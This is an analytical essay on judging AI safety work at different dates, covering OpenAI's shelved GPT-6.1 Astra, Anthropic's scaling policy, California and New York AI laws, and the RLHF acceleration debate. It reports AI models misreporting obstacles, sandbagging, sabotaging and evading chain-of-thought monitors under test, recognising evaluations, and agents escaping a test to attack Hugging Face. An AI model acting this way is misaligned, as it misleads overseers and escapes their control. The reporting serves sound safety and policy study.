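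The model had improved by giving up less easily on hard tasks, but a persistent model may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

Someone judging at the end of September would have had good reason to think OpenAI's safety staff were effective. They had found a fault before release, and the company had given up a major product just before its developer conference. A safety team's standing within a company is hard to observe from outside until the team asks for a major sacrifice. This episode suggests that the July merger had not destroyed that standing, though one case can't show whether the merger strengthened or weakened it.

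By late November the benefit looked smaller. OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Terra is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and be honest about obstacles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November to replace the shelved flagship.

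OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the replacement did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the September release, on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short on honest reporting, among other things. The replacement may still be more honest than that shelved model, because the card's comparison is with GPT-6 Astra. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from users for at most seven weeks before its successor arrived, so most of the decision's lasting value depends on what OpenAI fixed in that time.

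### How much credit earlier teams deserve

Some of OpenAI's current practices clearly started with earlier teams. Brundage writes that his teams began its external red teaming, in which outsiders look for ways to make a model misbehave, and led the work on its first several system cards, which report on a model's tests and risks. He was judging his own work, but OpenAI has kept both practices since those teams ended. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation.

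The connection with Superalignment is weaker. Its plan included deliberately training misaligned models to check that OpenAI's techniques would detect them. OpenAI does something similar in 2026 when it tells models to evade its monitors and checks whether the monitors catch them. But other researchers could have arrived at the idea independently, and no account of the shelving links the 2023 team to the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

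OpenAI also had newer reasons to be careful. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September it concluded that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws with little human guidance. *Safety overview* (2026) lists the precautions OpenAI took for models of this class, including an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Commercial motives may have mattered too, since customers don't want a model that misreports its work.

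The same problem arose with the invented lab, which might have built a safety team after an accident anyway. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely OpenAI was to run equally good tests in 2026, and act on them, without the earlier teams. If the chance was 70 percent, those teams would deserve credit for 30 percent of whatever the shelving achieved.

Brundage's argument for early influence is mostly about culture. He warned that what OpenAI's staff say and do "may create positive or negative path dependencies" as the company begins to handle extremely advanced AI. Path dependence means that early choices make some later ones easier and others harder. Brundage thought culture mattered especially at AI companies because regulation leaves so many decisions to their staff. If a company publishes unflattering test results for several years, for example, stopping becomes awkward. Likewise, a company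 that fails to deliver compute to one safety team may find it easier to fail again.

The verdicts of 2024 and 2026 concern different things, so the second doesn't reverse the first. In 2024 people were judging the Superalignment team, largely by whether OpenAI had kept its promise, while in 2026 they were judging the whole safety organisation by whether it could stop a release. The public evidence doesn't establish that Superalignment itself had a large effect on safety at either date, or that its effect switched between positive and negative.

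### Old methods on newer models

A safety team's work can prove useful late only if its methods still work on later models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) names three methods that have had much of the attention in alignment research. Two of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and constitutional AI, have references from 2022. RLHF trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, while constitutional AI has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. The third, deliberative alignment, dates from December 2024 and teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

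Their prominence in research doesn't show how much current products rely on them, but OpenAI's account shows that the general approach has survived. The company attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment partly to how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, according to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

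Other methods are becoming less effective. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, depends on the model putting its real intentions into that text. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI cautions that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it asked the model to evade monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evasion in some tests, and Mowshowitz expects the method will soon have little if any value where it matters most.

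Evaluations can lose value as well. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, evaluations like those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra could miss the same fault in a later model. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that similar scores from one model to the next mean OpenAI is losing ground. In the stock model, d rises when methods lose value faster. If d rises from 10 to 30 percent a year, the team in the example needs almost three more years to break even, and the critical date may come before then.

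### Whether safety teams speed up AI

Safety teams may also do harm by making AI easier to sell. A customer is more likely to leave an AI agent alone with important files if it stays within its instructions, so much alignment work is also product work. The best-known example is RLHF, which helped turn language models into popular products. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned". If safety work brings in revenue and the company spends it on compute, the critical date may come sooner.

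Safety teams also give companies credibility, which can come as soon as the team is announced. OpenAI could take credit for Superalignment's compute in July 2023, long before anyone could check whether the team had received it. Its new programme for outside evaluators has drawn a similar complaint. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

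In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, so its results can't be judged until 2027.

The usual reply to the charge of acceleration is that if better-behaved models are profitable, companies will pay for the work of making them even if nobody who worries about catastrophe joins. The acceleration would then have happened anyway, along with any safety gain from the same work, so the safety team deserves neither blame nor credit for it. The team's contribution is the work that the company would otherwise have neglected. Brundage accepts that commercial incentives encourage safety in some ways, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to rely on them, especially for unfamiliar or unlikely catastrophes.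 When he left OpenAI, he still called safety work there particularly valuable.

Some of OpenAI's recent choices support this reply. The company now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools, which it says takes significant compute, and it delayed a product it wanted to sell by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The reply is weaker when a company closes a safety team early, because the company may keep the credibility it gained from announcing the team without doing the research that would have justified it. If that credibility sped up AI development at all, announcing Superalignment and closing it ten months later could have been worse than never setting it up.

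## Norms, company commitments and laws over time

A safety team mainly affects the company that employs it, but other companies may copy a rule that one company adopts, and a legislature may eventually make it compulsory. A norm is a practice that people in an industry expect of one another, whether or not the law requires it. Norms spread slowly, so someone who judges a pledge early may miss most of its effect, and someone who judges it late may credit it with laws that would have passed anyway.

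### From one company's rule to an enforced law

Suppose the invented lab decides that outside testers must examine each new model for a month before release. In year one it alone loses a month of sales, and only its own customers are safer. In year two, three rivals copy the rule, which protects more people and reduces the lab's disadvantage. In year four a legislature requires the month of testing, but the rule doesn't really bind unwilling companies until year five, when a regulator fines the first company to skip it. An evaluator in year two could reasonably judge the lab's decision to be expensive and mostly symbolic.

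The lab may also drop the rule before year four. A rival that skips the testing gets a month's head start on every model and can spend the extra revenue on the next one, so keeping the rule puts the lab at a growing disadvantage. That disadvantage shrinks if rivals copy the rule, and an enforced law removes most of it, at least against competitors under the same law.

Suppose ten companies adopt the rule, each has a 20 percent chance of dropping it in any year, and a law takes three years to pass. Each company then has a 51 percent chance of still keeping the rule when the law passes. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten have kept it is about 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one has is about 99.9 percent. Legislators looking for a working example will probably find one even after much of the industry has dropped the rule. In practice companies watch each other, so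 when one drops the rule, others become more likely to follow, and legislators may copy a weaker rule that replaced the original.

The order of events doesn't show that the lab's rule caused the law. A frightening accident in year two could have led the rivals and the legislature to the same idea independently.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It demonstrated the model to some journalists, released a partial version and published the whole model in November. A staged release like this lets a developer look for harm before giving more people access.

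Many academic researchers called the stated dangers overblown or disingenuous at the time, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Some suspected a publicity stunt, and one AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model.

By March 2025 OpenAI partly agreed with them. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" and attributes that caution to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. The company now expects gradual progress and prefers iterative deployment, in which it releases each system, learns from how people use it and improves the safeguards.

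Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, rejected this history. He said the release was an early example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He also said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a leap. He worried that the new account would place the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to hold a model back.

Mowshowitz accepts that GPT-2 turned out to do no notable harm, but argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the concerns about it look silly only in hindsight. Critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, which OpenAI could not have undone after people downloaded it. Mowshowitz argues that the staged release let OpenAI test whether the model was harmless while it could still change course.

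Between 2019 and 2025 people learned that GPT-2 was close to harmless, which means that OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model prevented little misuse. This is weak evidence about whether OpenAI chose well in 2019, when nobody knew how harmful the model would be. The delay's effect on misuse was small throughout and didn't switch between good and bad. The delay could still have mattered a great deal if it taught companies to hold models back.

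Companies now hold some models back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting. The GPT-2 release in 2019 could plausibly have influenced this caution, because Amodei helped lead research at OpenAI at the time. But either of two other changes could explain the caution on its own: newer models are far more dangerous, and companies now mostly sell access through their own servers, which makes gradual release easy.

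Planning documents for later releases would be good evidence of a link to GPT-2 if they cited it or used procedures developed for it. So would a finding that companies employing people who had worked on GPT-2 began holding models back earlier than equally advanced companies without such staff. For now, the main evidence is the testimony of Brundage, who was defending his own work, and OpenAI's account describes a break with its 2019 approach.

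The 2025 verdict may change again. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each one changes little. If a new model is much more capable than the last, OpenAI may find its 2019 approach more useful than it expected.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Its if-then commitments require the company to introduce stricter safeguards when a model reaches a given level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outran the safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment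 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

The pledge had an escape clause. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Few people seem to have read the policy that way. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out.

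Version 3.0 dropped the pause pledge in February 2026. It divides the old commitments into things Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do and things it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires regular risk reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic (2026) assessed the first two and a half years of its policy. It said the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade others of the danger, but this mostly failed because the tests gave ambiguous results. By the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were already available. Anthropic also said that government had moved slowly and that some of the security measures planned for later models looked impossible for one company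 alone.

Competition was part of the reason for the change. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety pledges were worth anything.

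Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first viewed Anthropic's policy negatively but became more positive within weeks. The policy had no new effects in that time, but they had read it more closely and decided that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They still feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without publishing more in return.

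### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

One threshold in the new policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, with automation plausibly responsible for much of it. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

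On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the policy now calls for closer records of AI development, ambitious security research and systematic alignment tests. Under the old wording, inadequate safeguards would have implied a pause, unless Anthropic used its escape clause.

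Anthropic then slowed down voluntarily, announcing on 30 November that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay freed staff who helped find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check the new one. It still thinks something was postponed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

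Someone judging Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge could point in February to a broken promise and in December to an actual delay. But the delay doesn't show that the decision was harmless, since Anthropic might have paused for longer under the old policy.

Williams and Freund report an argument that dropping the commitment to pause did some good. A company that must pause when it reaches a threshold has a reason to deny reaching it. The November declaration fits this argument, since declaring had become much less burdensome. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and its duties to investors may explain the declaration just as well. Anthropic had also activated the weapons safeguards in 2025 without being sure that its models required them, so it sometimes acts even when doing so is burdensome.

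### Did the policy cause the rules that followed?

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how copying can happen. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but notes that candidates may praise the practice partly to fit in at Anthropic.

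Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including how they would handle increasingly capable models. At a later summit, 16 companies signed commitments on frontier safety, which OpenAI claims its framework helped inspire. Governments may therefore have influenced some of the later frameworks more than Anthropic did. Dated drafts would help to settle how much influence Anthropic had. If OpenAI began drafting its framework before September 2023, Anthropic could at most have influenced the details, but borrowed thresholds or wording would be strong evidence of copying.

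The link from company frameworks to law is easier to see. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). This supports the claim that company practice helped legislators decide what to require. But the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, before the RSP existed, so the RSP can't have caused the law behind the code and more plausibly influenced the details.

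But the laws turned the commitment to publish a framework into a legal duty and left out the pledge to pause. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish and lets them choose most of its contents. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, which Mowshowitz treats as a sign that a company will give the state one document and keep another for its real decisions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the compliance framework contains nothing binding on models Anthropic uses internally. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic dropped the pause pledge the next month.

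### SB 1047 and the state laws

California's earlier attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost while ignoring smaller ones in dangerous uses.

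Judged by the laws it had produced, the decision to introduce SB 1047 would have looked like a failure on the day Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which was also written by Senator Scott Wiener. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require audits, and its fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is little compared with the revenue from a successful frontier model.

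There is good evidence that the failed bill, SB 1047, led to the law, SB 53. Wiener sponsored both. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that experts would help California develop a better approach. Their 2025 report recommended more transparency, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53. This link is more direct than any between GPT-2 and later releases.

Whether SB 1047 made regulation stronger or faster depends on what Wiener would have done without it. If he would have done nothing in 2024, the bill probably brought SB 53 forward. But if he would have started with a transparency bill, Newsom might have signed it in 2024, in which case SB 1047 delayed California's law by a year. Internal drafts and interviews with Newsom's staff could show which is more likely.

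New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so the Californian law can't have caused the New York bill. SB 53 did influence the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. She presented the act as building on that framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315. The order alone is weak evidence that California influenced Illinois, but definitions or thresholds copied from SB 53 would show that the drafters of SB 315 had used it.

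A federal law could still override the state laws. Amodei says he publicly fought a 2025 attempt to block state regulation without replacing it with federal rules. In October 2026 Anthropic faced criticism over a leaked draft bill that would have replaced significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. By the end of November Amodei was arguing that federal rules should mainly be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. If Congress passes a weak law that overrides the states, the verdict on a decade of state work could change before most of that work's effects arrive.

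### The letters of 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading lab stopped training, so by September the letter had failed to achieve its stated goal.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, judged the letter by a different measure that month. He told *The Guardian* that it had had more impact than he expected, because politicians had begun to discuss the danger. The United States Senate had held hearings and Britain was preparing its summit. But OpenAI's models alone might have alarmed politicians. The company had released GPT-4 only eight days before the letter appeared, and ChatGPT less than four months before that. Government papers in which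 the organisers of the summit or the hearings cited the letter would be better evidence of its influence than the timing.

In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a new letter, "Pacing the Frontier". No leading lab had endorsed the 2023 letter. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

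The 2023 letter may have made talk of slowing down respectable, as its supporters might say, but AI also changed enormously in those three years. Amodei says that everything is now happening faster and that AI is passing human abilities in one field after another. He still rejects the letter's demand for a pause, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Interviews with lab leaders, or records of who organised both letters, could show how much the first contributed to the second.

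The essay's early influence is easier to trace. Altman publicly agreed with it and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, so OpenAI was responding to Anthropic's example. Later in September, the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that Amodei says supports similar steps. The essay may have contributed to the accord, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and officials had their own reasons to act.

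The practice spread within days but weakened within weeks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's programme, like OpenAI's, falls short of the pledge, partly because both companies have commercial secrets to protect. Someone judging in September would have seen a new norm spreading unusually fast, but by December they would also have seen what the companies left out.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the law would require risk assessments before training, internal use and release, along with outside audits and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Authorities could stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards didn't match its capabilities. That last proposal closely resembles the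 pause pledge Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, except that it would bind rivals too.

Anthropic has so far imposed a waiting period of only 14 days on itself, as an experiment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but says it doesn't go far enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, because he expects that making the risk very small will take many years. On that view, even a law containing everything Amodei asks for would leave most of the danger.

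### Whether early advocacy delayed regulation

Another view is that the early campaigns did harm. The 2023 letter and SB 1047 proposed strong measures while models were still fairly limited, which gave opponents time to organise and the public time to tire of warnings before the danger became obvious. If this is right, the campaigns would have looked better in 2023, when they quickly gained attention, than in 2025, after campaigners had slowly lost credibility.

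In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and blamed it for a rush of state regulation. Investors and technology executives had set up a political fund of more than $100 million that year to oppose strict state rules. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. Tech Trenches dismisses Amodei's latest warning partly because similar ones have been around since 2019.

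But companies usually resist costly rules, and Donald Trump's administration, which took office in January 2025, wanted faster AI development for economic and strategic reasons. Both would probably have opposed regulation even without the letter or SB 1047. Showing that advocacy caused the delay would require evidence that donors or officials changed their position because of it, such as private messages from the time. It would also help to show that states where campaigners pushed early ended up with later or weaker laws than similar states where they waited. California fits the backlash view poorly, because it had the best-known failed bill and still passed a law within a year.

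## RLHF research and the funding of OpenAI, judged at different dates

People have argued for years about two decisions from 2017. A small group of researchers at OpenAI set out to train AI on human judgements of its behaviour, and a foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in a deal that included a seat on its board. The people behind both decisions wanted to make AI safer, but critics blame both decisions for speeding up its development.

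### RLHF before and after ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea behind RLHF in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge how much they would like the consequences of its actions, then train it to take the actions they rated highly. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical because human judgements are expensive to collect.

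Christiano never thought RLHF would be enough, because people can misjudge consequences and a capable AI might behave well only until it could overpower the people checking it. He hoped that once a basic version worked, more researchers would take these harder problems seriously and have something to build on.

The first version of RLHF worked surprisingly well in 2017, and a version for language models followed in 2019. An evaluator that year would have found a promising technique with hardly any commercial effect. Others at OpenAI later adapted the method for products. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and by January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

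In early 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF on the grounds that researchers learn more about how alignment methods fail by building and studying them than by arguing about them in advance. He added that RLHF shares its ingredients with more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He thought the harm was small, and his wild guess was that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

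He also said the most convincing objection was that safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent those years on methods better suited to small models. Most of the follow-up methods hadn't worked well on models up to the size of GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

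### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of added investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

Christiano first called Habryka's $10 billion figure unreasonable, but they were using different totals for AI investment. Habryka included all of large technology companies' internal spending on AI, which brought the 2023 total to between $200 billion and $500 billion. Measured against that total, $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano said he could probably accept.

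They still disagreed about how much the money would speed up AGI. Christiano guessed that without the ChatGPT release, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka expected the added money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much more intense.

Both ranges are for the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF was responsible for half of that effect, it accounted for four to eight weeks by Habryka's estimate. Christiano's figure for RLHF alone would be well below his one to four weeks, because he thought ChatGPT would have done nearly as well without RLHF.

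### Where the baseline ends and the horizon begins

Most of the gap between those figures comes from different assumptions about what OpenAI could have built without RLHF. Christiano thought it could have trained a similar product on examples of good conversations. He thought people were excited mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. Habryka thought good examples would have been much harder to produce, especially ones that would stop a chatbot from saying offensive things.

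A possible test came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a version of its Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened some users. One outside researcher guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took its behaviour as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough for a commercial product. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since older models trained without RLHF lacked some of its faults. The dispute stayed open because nobody outside the company knew how it had trained the chatbot.

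The baseline also includes what other labs would have done. Habryka pointed out that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano replied that somebody would certainly have built one once it mattered commercially. If so, the early research deserves less credit for any safety benefits too. Habryka complained that people defending RLHF had told him before that the work might well not happen without them.

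Christiano expected the public to discover how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. On this baseline, ChatGPT brought the rush of investment forward by about 15 weeks, and AGI would come 8 weeks sooner only if more than half of that gain lasted until AGI was built. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks would need a different baseline or a lasting change in the race to build AGI.

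Christiano also thought that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly. He expected this overhang, of public attention rather than chips, to cancel most of the benefit of the delay. He thought most useful safety research would happen once researchers had systems closer to the dangerous ones, which is why he favored giving up time now for more time later. Someone judging in 2023 would see the added investment, but not the slower growth or the safety research he expected to follow.

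*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects both of Christiano's arguments. Conjecture argues that a small early advance has large effects later because progress is exponential, and that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses their own. It also sees no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of users knew the trick for a few years before labs heard of it and began training models to use it, and Conjecture thinks this delay slowed progress a great deal.

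The point about exponential growth is weaker than it looks, because at a steady exponential rate a one-week head start brings every later milestone forward by only one week, including the dangerous one. The head start grows only if early success speeds up later growth, for instance by attracting money that wouldn't otherwise have come. Habryka describes such a mechanism in his argument about the race, so he has the better case for large downstream harm.

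### RLHF's successors in 2025 and 2026

Constitutional AI still uses the general approach, as does the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra. This fits Christiano's expectation that more advanced methods would build on the basic one.

In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Sam Altman calls the 2017 result "a rudimentary path to aligning an AI with human values". He lists it with two other foundational results from that year, one on a computer game and one on language, and writes that OpenAI knew it had to scale up all three with enormous computing power. Critics of RLHF could cite this passage too, because he presents a safety result as part of a general programme to build more powerful AI.

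Some critics also argue that RLHF hides problems. It rewards a model for answers that people like, so it can remove the visible signs of a fault without fixing the fault. Christiano replied in 2023 that researchers could still train models without RLHF for comparison, and that RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers.

OpenAI's monitoring tests on GPT-6 Astra produced something like those examples. The tests don't show that RLHF caused the model's ability to evade monitors, and they don't yet show that studying this ability will lead to a fix. Christiano's defence depends heavily on research like this leading to fixes. In 2026, the benefit he expected is still partly a forecast, whereas most of the commercial acceleration, whatever its size, has already happened.

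### The $30 million grant

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that treats AI risk as one of its main causes, recommended $10 million a year for three years for OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee work on safety and governance.

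Open Philanthropy reasoned partly from the critical date. It thought work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important in that case. It also wrote down questions to ask later: whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and whether the two organisations agreed about the main risks. After three years, it would also ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. This is close to what Woolcock asks of evaluators, although Open Philanthropy set no threshold for failure.

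The page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These personal ties matter for judging the quality of the choice, but they don't change the grant's effects.

The grant drew criticism within weeks. Some people had called the board seat cheap because $30 million was only about 3 percent of the money OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price was a problem because, if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else. He thought it wanted an endorsement from people known to worry about AI risk. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

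He had already argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that the organisation increased the danger. The grant therefore looked bad to him whether the money helped a harmful organisation expand or only gained it approval.

One reader couldn't think of anyone who trusted OpenAI more because of the grant. Hoffman answered that he was worried about somebody deciding a year later where to put their resources and taking the grant as a recommendation, not about people who already followed AI safety. That harm would have been very hard to see in April 2017.

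Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in an episode that Metacast's *Holden Karnofsky* (2023) dates to 3 January 2023. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal. But he called it highly debatable whether OpenAI had done more harm than good, since another company in its place might have cared less about the risks. He also thought the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

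### Did the money speed up OpenAI?

Someone involved in the grant later said that OpenAI would certainly have existed without it. Without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019. If that is right, the grant may even have slowed things down a little.

A sceptic answered with a simple model. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a result that attracts large investors. Thirty experiments would have a 26 percent chance of at least one success. But if OpenAI could already afford 200, its chance was 87 percent without the grant, and the grant's thirty would add only about 3.5 percentage points. If it could have drawn on the full billion dollars its founders had pledged, they would add almost nothing. The size of the harm depends on how much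 of the pledged money would have arrived, which few outsiders know.

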